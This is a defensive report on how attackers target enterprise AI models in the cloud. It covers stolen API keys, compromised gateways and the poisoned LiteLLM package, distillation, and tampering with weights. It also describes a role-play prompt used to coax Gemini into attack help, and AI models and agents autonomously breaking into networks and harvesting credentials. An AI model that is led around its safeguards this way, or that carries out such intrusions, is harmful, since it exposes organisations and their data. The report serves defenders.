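# Espionage against enterprise AI models in the cloud: how attackers target model access and weights

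## How companies run AI models in the cloud and what an intruder could take

Enterprise AI models are those that companies and public bodies use in their own work, for instance to draft letters, sort documents or search for new drugs. Many of them run in the cloud, on machines that a provider such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google owns and rents out. Espionage against such a model means secretly obtaining the model or its capabilities for a state or a competitor. Thieves also target these models for money, and some paying customers break a provider's rules to get more out of a model than they bought. How much any of them can get depends first on how the company runs the model, because the common arrangements put the valuable files in different places.

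### The parts of a hosted model

A trained model consists mostly of weights, which Google Cloud defines as the numerical values in a neural network that represent patterns learned from the training data. Inference means running the model to produce an output, such as a paragraph or a prediction.

Training a model to produce good weights costs far more than running it. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two leading models of the time, and put inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief who copies the weights avoids the cost of training. According to RAND, the thief then needs only computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of the network), which they may be able to infer from the structure of the weights. They can rent the computing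 power. Microsoft's *Announcing Foundry Managed Compute* (2026) lists a ready-made configuration that runs Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open model, on a single Nvidia A100 chip, priced at $3.95 an hour.

Companies often fine-tune a general model, training it further on their own examples so that it learns their vocabulary or tasks. Fine-tuning can either change the model's weights directly or leave them unchanged and produce an adapter, a small file of extra weights that specialises the model. An adapter is useless without the model it was trained for, but if that model is public, a thief needs to steal only the adapter.

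Cloud customers share the provider's machines, so the provider gives each customer a separate area, called a tenant. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls these areas accounts and Google Cloud calls them projects, though the boundaries differ in detail. Acting inside a tenant requires a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves an identity. Some credentials stay useful to a thief much longer than others. *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*, Anthropic's guide to using its Claude models through Microsoft's AI platform, describes two kinds. An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with each request, and it works until someone replaces or revokes it. A sign-in token typically expires after an hour. Anthropic tells customers to use tokens for its Mythos models, which it offers only to a limited set of customers.

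Identity and access management (IAM) is the cloud system that decides which person or program may perform which action on which resource, so a valid credential does not permit everything. Curry and Beanish (2025) call IAM Google Cloud's primary authorisation mechanism in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*. In Foundry, for example, an administrator can let one employee create or modify a deployed model and let another only call it. Model access in the narrow sense is the second permission, which lets someone send requests to a model and receive its answers without holding its weights.

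A company with several models may also use a model gateway, software that sits between the applications and the models, holds the keys and routes requests. Applications then don't need their own keys, but keeping the keys in one place makes gateways attractive to attackers. Cloud platforms concentrate access in a similar way. On Microsoft's Foundry, for example, open models running on rented chips share an address with the closed models and accept the same credentials, which Microsoft advertises as a convenience.

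### Three ways to run a model

A hypothetical hospital company uses three models. It calls a closed model to draft letters to patients. It runs an open-weight model, fine-tuned on its own records, to summarise patient notes. Its research department has trained a small drug-discovery model from scratch on laboratory results that nobody else has.

The letters depend on a closed model, meaning that its maker does not publish the weights. The hospital uses it through a managed model service, in which a cloud provider hosts models for customers to call. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS's managed model service, the Bedrock team owns and operates the account that holds the model, rather than the hospital or the model's maker. AWS's *Data protection* describes one such account per model maker in each region. AWS copies the maker's software into that account, and the maker then cannot access the account, its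 logs or customers' prompts. Microsoft likewise hosts OpenAI's models in its own Azure cloud, separately from any service that OpenAI runs.

The developer of a closed model sometimes runs it even when customers buy it through a cloud provider. AWS customers can use Claude through Bedrock, which AWS operates, or through a second service described in Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS*. Anthropic operates this second service and processes the data outside AWS's boundary, while AWS handles login, access control and billing. Anthropic also operates the Claude service in Foundry, even when it runs on Microsoft's machines. Someone trying to steal Claude's weights would therefore face different companies' defences depending on the route. The two AWS routes look much alike to someone holding the hospital's AWS credentials, which may give access to either.

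The hospital's main responsibility is controlling access. AWS protects the infrastructure and recommends that customers guard their account credentials, give each user only the permissions the job requires, turn on multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides the password) and log what users do. According to AWS's *Incident response in Amazon Bedrock*, AWS handles incidents in the service itself and customers handle those on their own side, so a stolen hospital key would presumably be the hospital's incident. Responsibility for the text of the letters is less clear. For some models, AWS keeps prompts and answers for up to 30 days to look for abuse, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, so patient details may be held in storage that AWS runs.

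For the patient notes, the hospital started from an open-weight model, whose maker has released the weights for anyone to download. Google Cloud lets customers deploy such a model inside their own project and private network, with full control over the environment. Microsoft lets customers either place the weights on dedicated virtual machines or use an interface to a copy that Microsoft hosts, which is effectively a managed service again. Google Cloud also lets customers deploy proprietary models from partner companies in their own projects, but they cannot export the weights of those models.

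According to RAND, once a developer has released a model publicly, securing particular copies of it has no value. The hospital does have to protect its own addition, meaning the altered weights or the adapter. These may be more sensitive than they look, because models can memorise pieces of their training data. Curry and Beanish recommend removing personal details before training to address this risk. If the hospital skipped that step, a copy of the fine-tuned model could contain fragments of patient notes.

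The hospital chooses where to store its altered weights, and they can easily end up in more than one place. A company that wants Bedrock to run a model it has customised elsewhere first puts the files in a bucket, a storage container in Amazon's S3 service. AWS's *Use Custom model import to import a customized open-source model* lists the required files, which are the weights in a standard format, a configuration file, and the files of the tokenizer, which cuts text into the pieces the model reads. Bedrock then runs the imported model behind its usual interface. Unless the company deletes the originals, the bucket still holds a complete copy. AWS caps these imports at 200 gigabytes for text models and 100 for models that also handle images or other media. RAND's analysis assumes frontier models that fill terabytes, which makes their theft easier to notice. Enterprise models are often much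 smaller, so their theft is harder to notice.

Customers take on more security duties as they run more of the system themselves. According to Microsoft, an organisation with its own data centre is responsible for everything, while a cloud customer passes some responsibilities to the provider, depending on whether it rents finished software, a platform or bare machines. Responsibility for patching, for example, varies by service. For supported runtimes on Foundry's managed chips, Microsoft updates the software around an open model while the model is running. A customer who builds the same setup on plain virtual machines must do every update. On Google's AI platform, Google Cloud produces corrected versions of its prebuilt software images, but customers must make sure they are using them.

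The hospital has the most to protect with its drug-discovery model. Suppose the research department trained it on SageMaker AI, the AWS service for building models. According to AWS's *How Amazon SageMaker AI Processes Training Output*, the service packs the finished model into a single compressed file and copies it to a storage location the customer has chosen. AWS's *ModelArtifacts* says such a package typically contains the trained parameters and a definition of how to compute the model's answers. The same file may therefore also give a thief the architecture, the other requirement on RAND's list. On AWS re:Post, Amazon's question-and-answer forum, a user who no longer had a local copy of a registered model asked how to get it back. The accepted answer was to look up the file's location, download it and unpack it. Anyone else with IAM permission to read that bucket could do the same.

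When a company builds its own models on Azure, Microsoft makes the customer responsible for securing the models, data and applications, and takes responsibility for the infrastructure itself. It advises against custom models except for organisations with "deep expertise in data science" and in the security and privacy questions AI raises. A hospital may well have data scientists but lack that security and privacy expertise. The provider's platform can also have flaws. SC Media reported that Unit 42, a security research team, had shown in a test environment how a malicious model could be used to steal other models from Google's Vertex AI platform. Google has since fixed the flaw. Someone who controls the server itself might also read weights from its memory, which confidential computing, a form of hardware encryption, aims to prevent.

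### Use, behaviour, weights and integrity

An intruder who gets at one of these models can take or damage four different things.

Use is the ability to send requests to the model and receive its answers on the victim's authority. It consumes the victim's money or capacity, and the answers may contain something valuable. It ends when the victim revokes the credential the intruder is using.

A model's behaviour is how it turns inputs into outputs, as far as someone can learn this from its answers. An outsider can collect many answers and train another model to imitate them, a technique called distillation. The new model approximates the original with different weights and keeps working after the outsider loses access to the original.

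Weights are the numbers a model learns during training. A copy of them is exact, and the owner cannot get it back. Whoever holds the copy can retrain the model, or run it on other hardware without the owner's limits or monitoring.

A model has integrity when the model itself, its training data, and the instructions and documents that steer it are as the owner approved them. An attacker can compromise integrity without stealing anything, leaving the owner to rely on a model that someone else has altered.

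Other classifications divide these risks slightly differently. RAND's study covers the theft, copying or "mimicry" of weights and sets aside integrity and the misuse of legitimate interfaces as separate problems. Grouping mimicry with theft suits a developer who wants to know how a rival might get an equivalent model, but it obscures a difference that matters to a defender, because an attacker needs the model's answers to imitate it and the weights file to steal it. Curry and Beanish separate controls on who can reach the weights from controls that verify nobody has changed them. They also treat model exfiltration (moving the model out of the victim's systems), tampering with its source and reverse engineering as distinct risks.

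Suppose an intruder finds the key that the hospital's letter software uses to call the closed model. The intruder can send the model requests within the key's limits, at the hospital's expense, but no number of requests will give them the weights, because neither the key nor the hospital's tenant provides access to them. A different intruder, with a credential that can read the research department's bucket but cannot call any model, could take the whole drug-discovery model in one download. The model's request log would not record the theft, because nobody sent the model a request. The only trace would be in the storage service's records, if the hospital keeps them. Permission to write to the same bucket is also dangerous, because it would let an intruder replace the model file with an altered version even without being able to read the original.

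| The hospital's model | Use | Behaviour | Weights | Integrity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model for letters | Yes, with a stolen key; the hospital pays | An imitation trained on collected answers; the main loser is the model's maker | Not through the hospital; the company that hosts the model holds them | The hospital's instructions and letter templates |
| Fine-tuned open-weight model for patient notes | Yes, with permission to call it | An imitation of the hospital's specialised version | The altered weights or the adapter; the original model is already public | Weights, adapter, tuning data and the instructions around them |
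| Drug-discovery model trained in-house | Yes, including predictions about molecules the intruder chooses | An imitation, if the intruder can collect enough predictions | The complete model, perhaps in a single file | Weights and laboratory data; altered ones could mislead research |

Some valuable things fall outside all four columns. One is patient notes, which are ordinary confidential data and not part of a model. Another is the know-how behind a model. A rival who learned how the hospital's researchers built their model might not need the file. In a follow-up to its study of weights, RAND examined how to protect this know-how, which it calls algorithmic insights. These insights are harder to guard than weights because they are spread more widely.

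### Espionage, crime and breach of terms

The same download can be espionage, crime for money, or a breach of terms. Espionage is the secret collection of information for a state or a competitor. The information may be the model's weights, its behaviour, or answers that the intruder gets by using it without authorisation. Crime for money is an intrusion made for income, for example by selling access to someone else's account or demanding a ransom. A breach of terms is a use that the contract with the provider forbids, and the person responsible may be a paying customer with a valid key. Microsoft runs automated checks on prompts and answers for signs of such breaches, has staff review some of what the checks flag, and can restrict or suspend an account.

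These categories overlap because they depend on different facts: who the information was collected for, what the collector hoped to gain, and which rule they broke. A criminal might copy the hospital's drug-discovery model to extort a payment and then sell it to a rival drug company. The thief has committed a crime for money, and the rival has engaged in espionage if it knew what it was buying and kept quiet about it. Or a competitor of the closed model's maker might open an account under a false name, pay every bill, and collect answers to train its own model against the terms of service. This is espionage in the sense used here, as well as a breach of terms, because the collection is secret and benefits a competitor, even though nobody has broken into anything. Whether a court would call it a crime may vary by country.

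Tampering fits the definition of espionage less well. Corrupting the drug-discovery model so that it steers researchers away from a promising compound is better called sabotage, even if a foreign intelligence service ordered it, because the attacker collects nothing. But if the change makes the model pass on patient details, it is a means of collection.

An intruder's motive is usually the hardest thing to establish. A log can record which credential read a file and when, and investigators may trace the connection to a particular network, but the log does not show who eventually received the file.

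## Who attacks enterprise AI models, and how well their aims are known

A company protecting its AI models needs a threat model, which sets out what it is protecting, who might attack it and what those attackers can do. The likely attackers are state hacking groups, criminals, competitors and insiders (people with legitimate access). Investigators usually have to infer these attackers' motives, and published accounts do not always make clear which claims are inferred.

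Criminals' aims tend to be the clearest, because criminals need to turn what they take into money. The model is often only a means of doing so. CrowdStrike (2026), an American security company, counted more than 90 organisations where attackers had fed malicious prompts to legitimate AI tools to steal credentials and cryptocurrency. Other criminals, such as the group TeamPCP, have attacked the software around AI models to get the credentials it handles. Some break in and sell the access. According to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026), such brokers advertised access to 277 technology companies, nearly 30% more than a year earlier.

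Competitors have a more obvious interest in the model itself. In February 2026, Google's *Our new report details the latest ways threat actors are misusing AI* described frequent attempts by private firms around the world to extract the abilities of Google's models from the answers they give. Google called this a type of corporate espionage.

### RAND's five classes of attacker

Attackers' capabilities are a separate question from their aims. In its 2024 study of model weights, RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity" (OC) by the people, time and money behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up on know-how, uses the same definitions.

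| Class | Work comparable to that of | Budget for the operation | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some professional expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | Hobbyists; untargeted attacks by more experienced hackers |
| OC2 | One broadly capable professional, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers; capable groups attacking low-priority targets |
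| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders |
| OC4 | 100 people with varied skills, for a year | Up to $10 million | Leading state-sponsored groups and many foreign intelligence agencies |
| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for years | Up to $1 billion | The few highest-priority operations of the most capable states |

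The classes describe operations rather than organisations, so the same state group might mount an OC2 operation against one company and an OC4 operation against another. The classes lie on a continuum and differ in more than money. An OC4 operation has a state's resources behind it, including legal cover and the ability to intercept communications. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can mount more than 100 such operations a year, enough to include targets much less prominent than a leading AI developer.

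Insiders are hard to classify by capability because they may have few technical skills and almost no budget, but they start with access that an outsider would have to work to gain. RAND puts them in OC3 with the criminal syndicates because robust protection against either takes a similar investment, though the specific measures differ.

RAND then asked experts which of 38 methods each class could use to get closer to a model's weights, assuming the victim was an average technology company with basic security. Eight of the methods seemed infeasible for the first three classes but feasible for OC4 or OC5. The experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about states. In the 2026 follow-up by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts thought several methods were feasible even for amateurs, including using exposed credentials, exploiting badly configured systems and deceiving staff. A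 state group attacking a poorly protected company may therefore not need its more advanced methods.

### The UNC6508 campaign

One espionage group with an interest in AI spent years inside medical research organisations, using fairly ordinary weaknesses to move around inside them. Whitsell, McGuiness and Umair (2026) described the campaign in *Public and Private Medical Community Targeted by China-Nexus Threat Actor*, written for Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers. They attribute the campaign to UNC6508, which they link to China. Google uses the label UNC for a cluster of activity it has not matched to an established group.

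The earliest break-in Google knows of took place in September 2023 at a North American medical research institution. The intruders entered through its server for REDCap, a web-based program that medical researchers use for surveys and databases. Google could not confirm how they got into the server, but an old version of REDCap is a plausible route. Administrators can keep old versions running beside the current one, and Google saw the group probing several organisations for vulnerable old versions.

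Three months later the group installed malware that Google calls INFINITERED, and nobody noticed it for more than a year. The malware recorded usernames and passwords as people logged in to REDCap, hid them in REDCap's database and copied itself into new versions when administrators upgraded the software.

The group then tried the stolen credentials elsewhere. Some also worked on another system, which gave the group an administrator account. It used this account to create a content compliance rule, a feature of office software that administrators normally use to manage emails containing particular words. The rule, whose name was misspelled "Patroit", checked sent and received messages against a list of keywords and contact details and silently copied every match to a Gmail account. Google had not previously seen a group linked to China use compliance rules in this way. The activity continued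 until at least November 2025. Google found INFINITERED at multiple organisations in the United States and Canada, notified them and disabled the Gmail account.

The search terms are unusually good evidence of what the group wanted because somebody had to choose them. Google thinks a person probably maintained the list by hand, since several terms were misspelled. Most of the terms related to defence and technology. Whitsell and colleagues list artificial intelligence among the subjects the group was after, along with US military operations in the Indo-Pacific, uncrewed vehicles and offensive cyber programmes. The search terms also included chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that caused an outbreak in China's Guangdong province from July 2025. Whitsell described the group's aims to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive, and gave autonomous defence and uncrewed vehicles as examples of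 advanced technology. The group's interest in AI may therefore have had more to do with weapons than with the models a hospital runs.

A search term about AI research does not show that anyone took a model's weights. The rule copied email, and mail systems generally refuse attachments larger than a few tens of megabytes. The weights of a mid-sized language model take up tens of gigabytes. An email might, however, hold a small adapter, a password, or a researcher's account of how the team trained its model. INFINITERED could also download files from the REDCap server, but a survey database is an unlikely place to keep a model.

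Google attributes the activity to UNC6508 with high confidence because the intrusions shared infrastructure, malware and types of target. It links the group to the Chinese state because the group's priorities match those of earlier Chinese espionage. That inference is reasonable, but matching priorities are weaker evidence than shared malware. Network records add little evidence of the group's origin, because it used compromised routers and similar devices to reach both the administrator account and the Gmail account through US-based addresses, hiding its location.

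Google also reported in September 2026 that it suspected UNC6508 of installing an open-weight model in cloud environments the group had already breached (Ticong, 2026, *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks*). Running the model on the victims' machines gave the attackers free computing power and let them avoid some of the monitoring that commercial AI services apply to their customers, so detection depended mostly on the victims' own security controls.

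The intruders brought their own model, one that anybody can download, so this was less an attack on enterprise AI than it sounds. If they had done the same to the hypothetical hospital, they would not have used or altered any of its three models, or copied their weights. The hospital would have lost chip time and money. But someone who can start machines in its cloud may also be able to read its storage. If the hospital found the intruders' model, it should therefore check its storage logs for a download of the drug-discovery model, though the finding would not be evidence that one had happened.

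The same findings include a more direct sign of interest. Gizmodo quoted Google as writing that UNC6508 was also "researching vulnerabilities in AI models themselves". The group might have been preparing to attack somebody's model, or it might equally have wanted to get around the restrictions on a model it was using.

### What CrowdStrike's figures count

A single campaign can't show how common this kind of spying is. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against such intrusions, publishes broader figures based on the groups it tracks and the intrusions it sees.

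CrowdStrike's June 2026 technology report linked China to more than 58% of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology companies, according to eWeek. The figure excludes ordinary crime and covers only one sector, so it isn't China's share of attacks on AI models. CrowdStrike also attributes 47% of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations to a North Korean group it calls FAMOUS CHOLLIMA. The two percentages add up to more than 100%, so they must be shares of different totals and are hard to combine.

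CrowdStrike also describes a campaign by MURKY PANDA, its name for a group it links to China, that used password spraying, which means trying a few common passwords on many accounts. In one summary, CrowdStrike wrote that the group had sprayed passwords "against" more than 340 organisations, mostly in the United States, with technology among the most affected sectors. In its press release, CrowdStrike wrote that the campaign "impacted" more than 340 US-based entities. The second wording sounds more like 340 successful break-ins, but a company can be targeted by password spraying without losing an account.

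The steepest reported rise is in CrowdStrike's general threat report of February 2026, which says that cloud intrusions by state-linked groups rose by 266% in 2025, while cloud intrusions of all kinds rose by 37%. The announcement doesn't give the number of intrusions behind either percentage, so the 266% rise may have started from a small base. CrowdStrike says the state-linked intrusions were meant to collect intelligence, which might mean AI models but might equally mean email or government documents. In the same report, activity linked to China rose by 38%, and logistics was the industry with the largest increase in targeting.

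CrowdStrike infers that AI is the motive, but the confidence of that claim varies between accounts of its report. The headline of the June press release says outright that China steals AI capabilities it can't build. In eWeek's account of the same report, the activity "appears" to be driven by interest in technology development, intellectual property, access to customers and AI capabilities, which are "likely" high-value targets. The inference is plausible, given China's stated goal of technological self-sufficiency. But a technology company also holds source code and a way into its customers' systems, and an intruder may want those more. To show that AI was the aim, an investigator would need more specific evidence, such as a search for model files or a list of search terms like UNC6508's.

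### Google's changing assessment

Google's view has shifted over 2026, though less than its reports might suggest at first. In February, Google wrote that it had not seen direct attacks by advanced state-type groups on generative AI products or frontier models (the most capable of their time). The extraction attempts it had seen came from private companies.

In May, Google described groups linked to China and North Korea that were using AI as a tool to look for software flaws, rather than attacking AI itself. One group told Google's Gemini model to act as a senior security auditor, hoping for help it might otherwise refuse. The report also covered attacks on the supply chain of AI software, in which a compromised component gave intruders a way into wider networks.

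In September, Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, summarised a broader claim from the new edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026). According to that edition, attackers were now going after proprietary AI assets and stealing access to paid AI services and cloud computing. The November edition, subtitled *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, opens by describing attackers' move from simple prompts to frameworks in which several AI agents work together without much human direction.

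The September findings are consistent with February's. In February, Google wrote only about state groups and frontier models. By September, it also included criminals among the attackers, and research, paid accounts and computing power among the targets. A state group could steal a company's AI research and run its own software on the company's machines without attacking a frontier model.

The February statement also did not rule out such attacks. RAND warns that public cases are only some of the real ones, and that most advanced intrusions last for years before discovery. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public. UNC6508 had been inside at least one research institution for more than two years by the time Google published its February report.

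In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of distilling American AI systems on an industrial scale. China rejected this accusation, the one that concerns AI most directly, eWeek reports. Distilling means copying a model through its answers, so the denial doesn't address the break-ins at research hospitals. The Chinese government has also denied for many years that it sponsors hacking. These denials are weak evidence either way, because a government would issue them whether or not it was responsible.

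### Insiders

Courts can sometimes establish an attacker's aims when technical investigators cannot. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer, of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. According to the US Department of Justice, he had uploaded thousands of pages of confidential material to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese technology companies.

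Under US law, economic espionage means stealing trade secrets while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government or its agents. The jury had to decide what Ding intended or knew, as well as what he did. Prosecutors had evidence of a kind that a company's security team would rarely see, including his application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he wrote about helping China develop world-class computing infrastructure.

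The material concerned the chips and software in Google's AI data centres, not model weights, and is closer to the know-how that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues studied. Experts in their study considered human intelligence the highest-priority threat, ahead of hacking. It includes bribery, planted job candidates and coaxing secrets out of staff. Employees can also unintentionally give away a valuable technique in casual conversation.

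In a more recent case, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer in October 2026 whom they accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed model weights, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested...* (2026). The Chinese news outlet Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. A device in a meeting room could pick up strategy or research ideas, but not weights. Both the act and any motive remain allegations until a court decides the case.

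Some insiders use deception to get hired. CrowdStrike reports that the North Korean group FAMOUS CHOLLIMA has used AI-enhanced false identities and American front companies to win remote IT jobs. CrowdStrike says the technology sector's remote, well-paid roles have long attracted such operatives, so their aim may be the wages. But an operative who came for the salary still has an employee's credentials and could use or sell them.

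### When AI does the attacker's work

RAND's classes rest on the idea that a capable attack takes skilled people, time and money. AI models now supply much of the skill very cheaply.

The clearest evidence comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. It built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every completed run. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. As recently as April, the institute had announced the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended network.

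GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute put the median cost at $168. RAND assumes an amateur attacker has several days and $1,000.

The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off the safeguards meant to stop the public versions from helping with attacks. A setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. No security team was watching, so the models did not need to avoid detection. A real team might have caught them, although UNC6508 collected researchers' passwords for more than a year without anyone noticing.

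Another tester's results suggest that the missing defenders matter. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that evaluates AI models, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate at finding and exploiting software flaws was 100%, up from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. At avoiding detection, the two models scored 52% and 51%. Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems but had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. The two testers' results are compatible because they used different targets, and together they suggest that these models have improved faster at breaking in than at staying hidden.

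The safeguards are less reassuring than the other conditions because they apply to people who use the model through its provider. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on someone else's machines, as Google suspects UNC6508 of doing, no provider can refuse the request or close the account.

Criminals have also begun to use AI agents in real attacks. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) describes a financially motivated attacker whose agents collected thousands of credentials in less than six hours. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has responded to the Zero Energy results by telling organisations to reassess their resilience.

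RAND's definitions hold up better than its examples when attackers use AI models. RAND defines each class by what an operation can achieve, measured against the work of a given number of people over a given time. An attack equal to the work of ten professionals is therefore an OC3 attack even if one person ran it overnight with an AI model. But the assumption that a lone amateur belongs in OC1 no longer holds. RAND warned in 2024 that the feasibility of some methods might change substantially over time. The top two classes should hold up best, because they also depend on things an AI model can't provide, such as legal protection, recruited spies and people who can physically enter a building.

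At a company like the hypothetical hospital, an opportunist who stumbles on a credential may therefore be able to do what used to take a professional team. The intruder could also be harder to identify. Investigators have traditionally suspected a state when they found custom malware and a well-planned campaign, because few others could afford them. Those signs are much weaker evidence of a state if a criminal can have an AI model write the malware and plan the campaign for a few hundred dollars.

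## How intruders reach a model

Attackers rarely start with the model itself. In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group described frontier models as "highly resilient to direct compromise" and the software that connects them to other systems as more vulnerable. That software often holds credentials, and a single working credential may be enough to reach the model.

Intruders can steal credentials from developers, break into a gateway, insert malicious code into software a company installs, or exploit a flaw in the cloud platform. The evidence on platform flaws comes mainly from tests by researchers. Criminals have used the other three routes in real attacks.

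### Stolen keys

A developer needs a key to test a program that calls a hosted model. The quickest way to supply the key is to paste it into the code or a configuration file. If the developer later uploads the folder to a shared code repository, everyone who can read the repository can read the key. Even if the developer then deletes the key, it normally remains in the earlier versions of the file that the repository keeps.

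Coding assistants, the AI tools that write and edit code on a developer's machine, give thieves more places to find credentials. An assistant needs a credential to reach its model, and often others for the databases and services it works with. Many assistants keep these in ordinary files in predictable folders, where malware that already searches for saved passwords can copy them too.

Some thieves handle stolen keys in bulk. *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* (Coker, 2026) reports that Google found a server running a system called Recon. Shortly afterwards, the server began running a live dashboard for organising, checking and managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including API keys for cloud and AI services. Checking is useful to thieves because many keys in a large collection probably no longer work. The total covers secrets of every kind, so the number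 of AI keys may be much smaller.

Thieves also target users of One API and New API, platforms that pool access to AI services, according to ITPro's *Google says hacker groups are using Gemini to augment attacks*. Many of these users live in countries that censor AI. Because access is pooled, one theft can expose several accounts.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, traced the theft of thousands of credentials to an attacker who had broken into an organisation's cloud infrastructure, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. The attacker then built an attack system from a coding chatbot, a prompt and written playbooks for AI agents. The agents collected the credentials in less than six hours, fixing errors and switching network addresses without an operator. Their traffic looked legitimate because it came from the victim's own addresses.

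Techzine reports that the credentials belonged to third parties, so the attacker was using one victim's cloud to steal from others. The six hours cover planning, building and running the campaign, but not the original break-in.

### Gateways and other control points

A gateway is a better target than one developer's laptop because of the keys it stores. *When AI infrastructure becomes the target* (Gund and Maniath, 2026) describes Microsoft's investigations of attacks on a gateway and on two other kinds of software that companies run around their models.

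The gateway was LiteLLM, a widely used open-source program, and attackers could reach it from outside the company. Microsoft has high confidence that they got in through it, and their activity fits a combination of two published flaws. One let a logged-in user run commands on the machine through a testing feature, and the other could let an outsider skip the login in some configurations.

Once inside, the attackers read the settings that the gateway had loaded at startup, including keys for model providers, the gateway's master key, and the address and password of its database. They used the password to copy database records, including virtual keys, which are substitutes that a gateway issues so that teams don't have to share the real keys. A virtual key works only through the gateway. A provider's key is more dangerous to lose because a thief can use it to call the model directly, even after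 the company has shut the gateway down.

The attackers also prepared the machine to mine cryptocurrency and removed scheduled tasks left by rival miners. They added their own login key so they could return, and disguised their programs as ordinary system services.

The second program Microsoft investigated was RAGFlow, which finds relevant passages in a company's documents and passes them to a model. The attackers first made the server fetch a web address they supplied, apparently to see how it would respond. Several days later, they ran their own code on the server. Microsoft has high confidence that they entered through the exposed application, but low confidence about which flaw they used, because it couldn't distinguish between several candidates from its monitoring data.

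They then changed RAGFlow's startup files so that hidden code loaded with the program. Whenever someone added or changed a model provider in the settings, this code sent the attackers the provider's name, the model and the key. If a company noticed that its key was being misused and entered a new one, the attackers would have received the new key too.

Kestra, the third program, runs workflows, which are sequences of automated tasks such as fetching data, processing it and calling a model. Microsoft has high confidence that the attackers exploited a flaw that let them bypass the login. Because Kestra is built to run tasks, they could then run commands without another exploit by creating a malicious workflow. The workflow read the settings of other programs on the same machine, which can include cloud keys and database passwords, and started a cryptocurrency miner. A later task collected more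 data and put it in Kestra's own storage, which left fewer separate files for investigators to find.

Several of the malicious programs had a tidy structure, careful error handling and explanatory comments, all common in AI-generated code. Microsoft draws no conclusion about who or what wrote them.

Microsoft says the attackers in all three cases aimed to steal credentials, keep access and make money from the machines. This fits the RAGFlow case less well, because Microsoft saw no mining there and the attackers seem to have mainly wanted model keys. Nothing Microsoft describes points to espionage or an attempt to copy weights. It also doesn't describe anyone using the stolen keys to call a model, although that is their obvious use.

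How much an intruder gains depends on the compromised program's permissions. An intruder who compromised the gateway behind the hypothetical hospital's letter software could only use the closed model. A workflow system that trained the drug-discovery model would probably hold a credential for the bucket where the finished weights are stored, so an intruder who compromised it could steal them.

### Malicious code in trusted packages

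Attackers can also tamper with a gateway before a company installs it. Programmers build much of their software from ready-made packages downloaded from public registries such as PyPI (for Python) and npm (for JavaScript). An attacker who publishes an altered version of a popular package can run code at every company that installs that version.

In March 2026, the criminal group TeamPCP, which Google calls UNC6780 and CrowdStrike calls ALTERED SPIDER, compromised a series of software tools and packages. According to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026), the campaign began on 19 March with Trivy, a security scanner. It continued on npm and reached KICS, a scanner made by Checkmarx. Two malicious versions of LiteLLM appeared on PyPI on 24 March, and two of telnyx, a package for a communications service, appeared on 27 March.

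The attack on Trivy, a security tool, made the attack on LiteLLM possible. LiteLLM's developers used Trivy in their build pipeline, the automated system that tests and publishes new versions of a program. According to Red Sky Alliance's *LiteLLM PYTHON*, the compromise of Trivy gave TeamPCP a LiteLLM maintainer's PyPI credentials. The group could then publish under the project's name.

PyPI quarantined the package after about three hours. LiteLLM gets roughly 3.4 million downloads a day, which averages about 425,000 every three hours. The number of affected companies is presumably far lower, because many downloads are of older versions and one company's systems may download the same package many times a day. The malware was easy to notice, because production systems running LiteLLM started crashing on 24 March with processors at 100%, according to Trend Micro.

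TeamPCP sought credentials that would give it deeper access to its victims' systems. Google found that the group's credential-stealing program, which Google calls SANDCLOCK, extracted AWS keys and GitHub tokens from build systems. TeamPCP then made money from the stolen credentials by working with ransomware and extortion groups. In May, Google wrote only that the LiteLLM compromise could expose AI keys on a considerable scale. By September, according to Coker, Google had observed the group collecting credentials for AI tools and selling them to other criminals.

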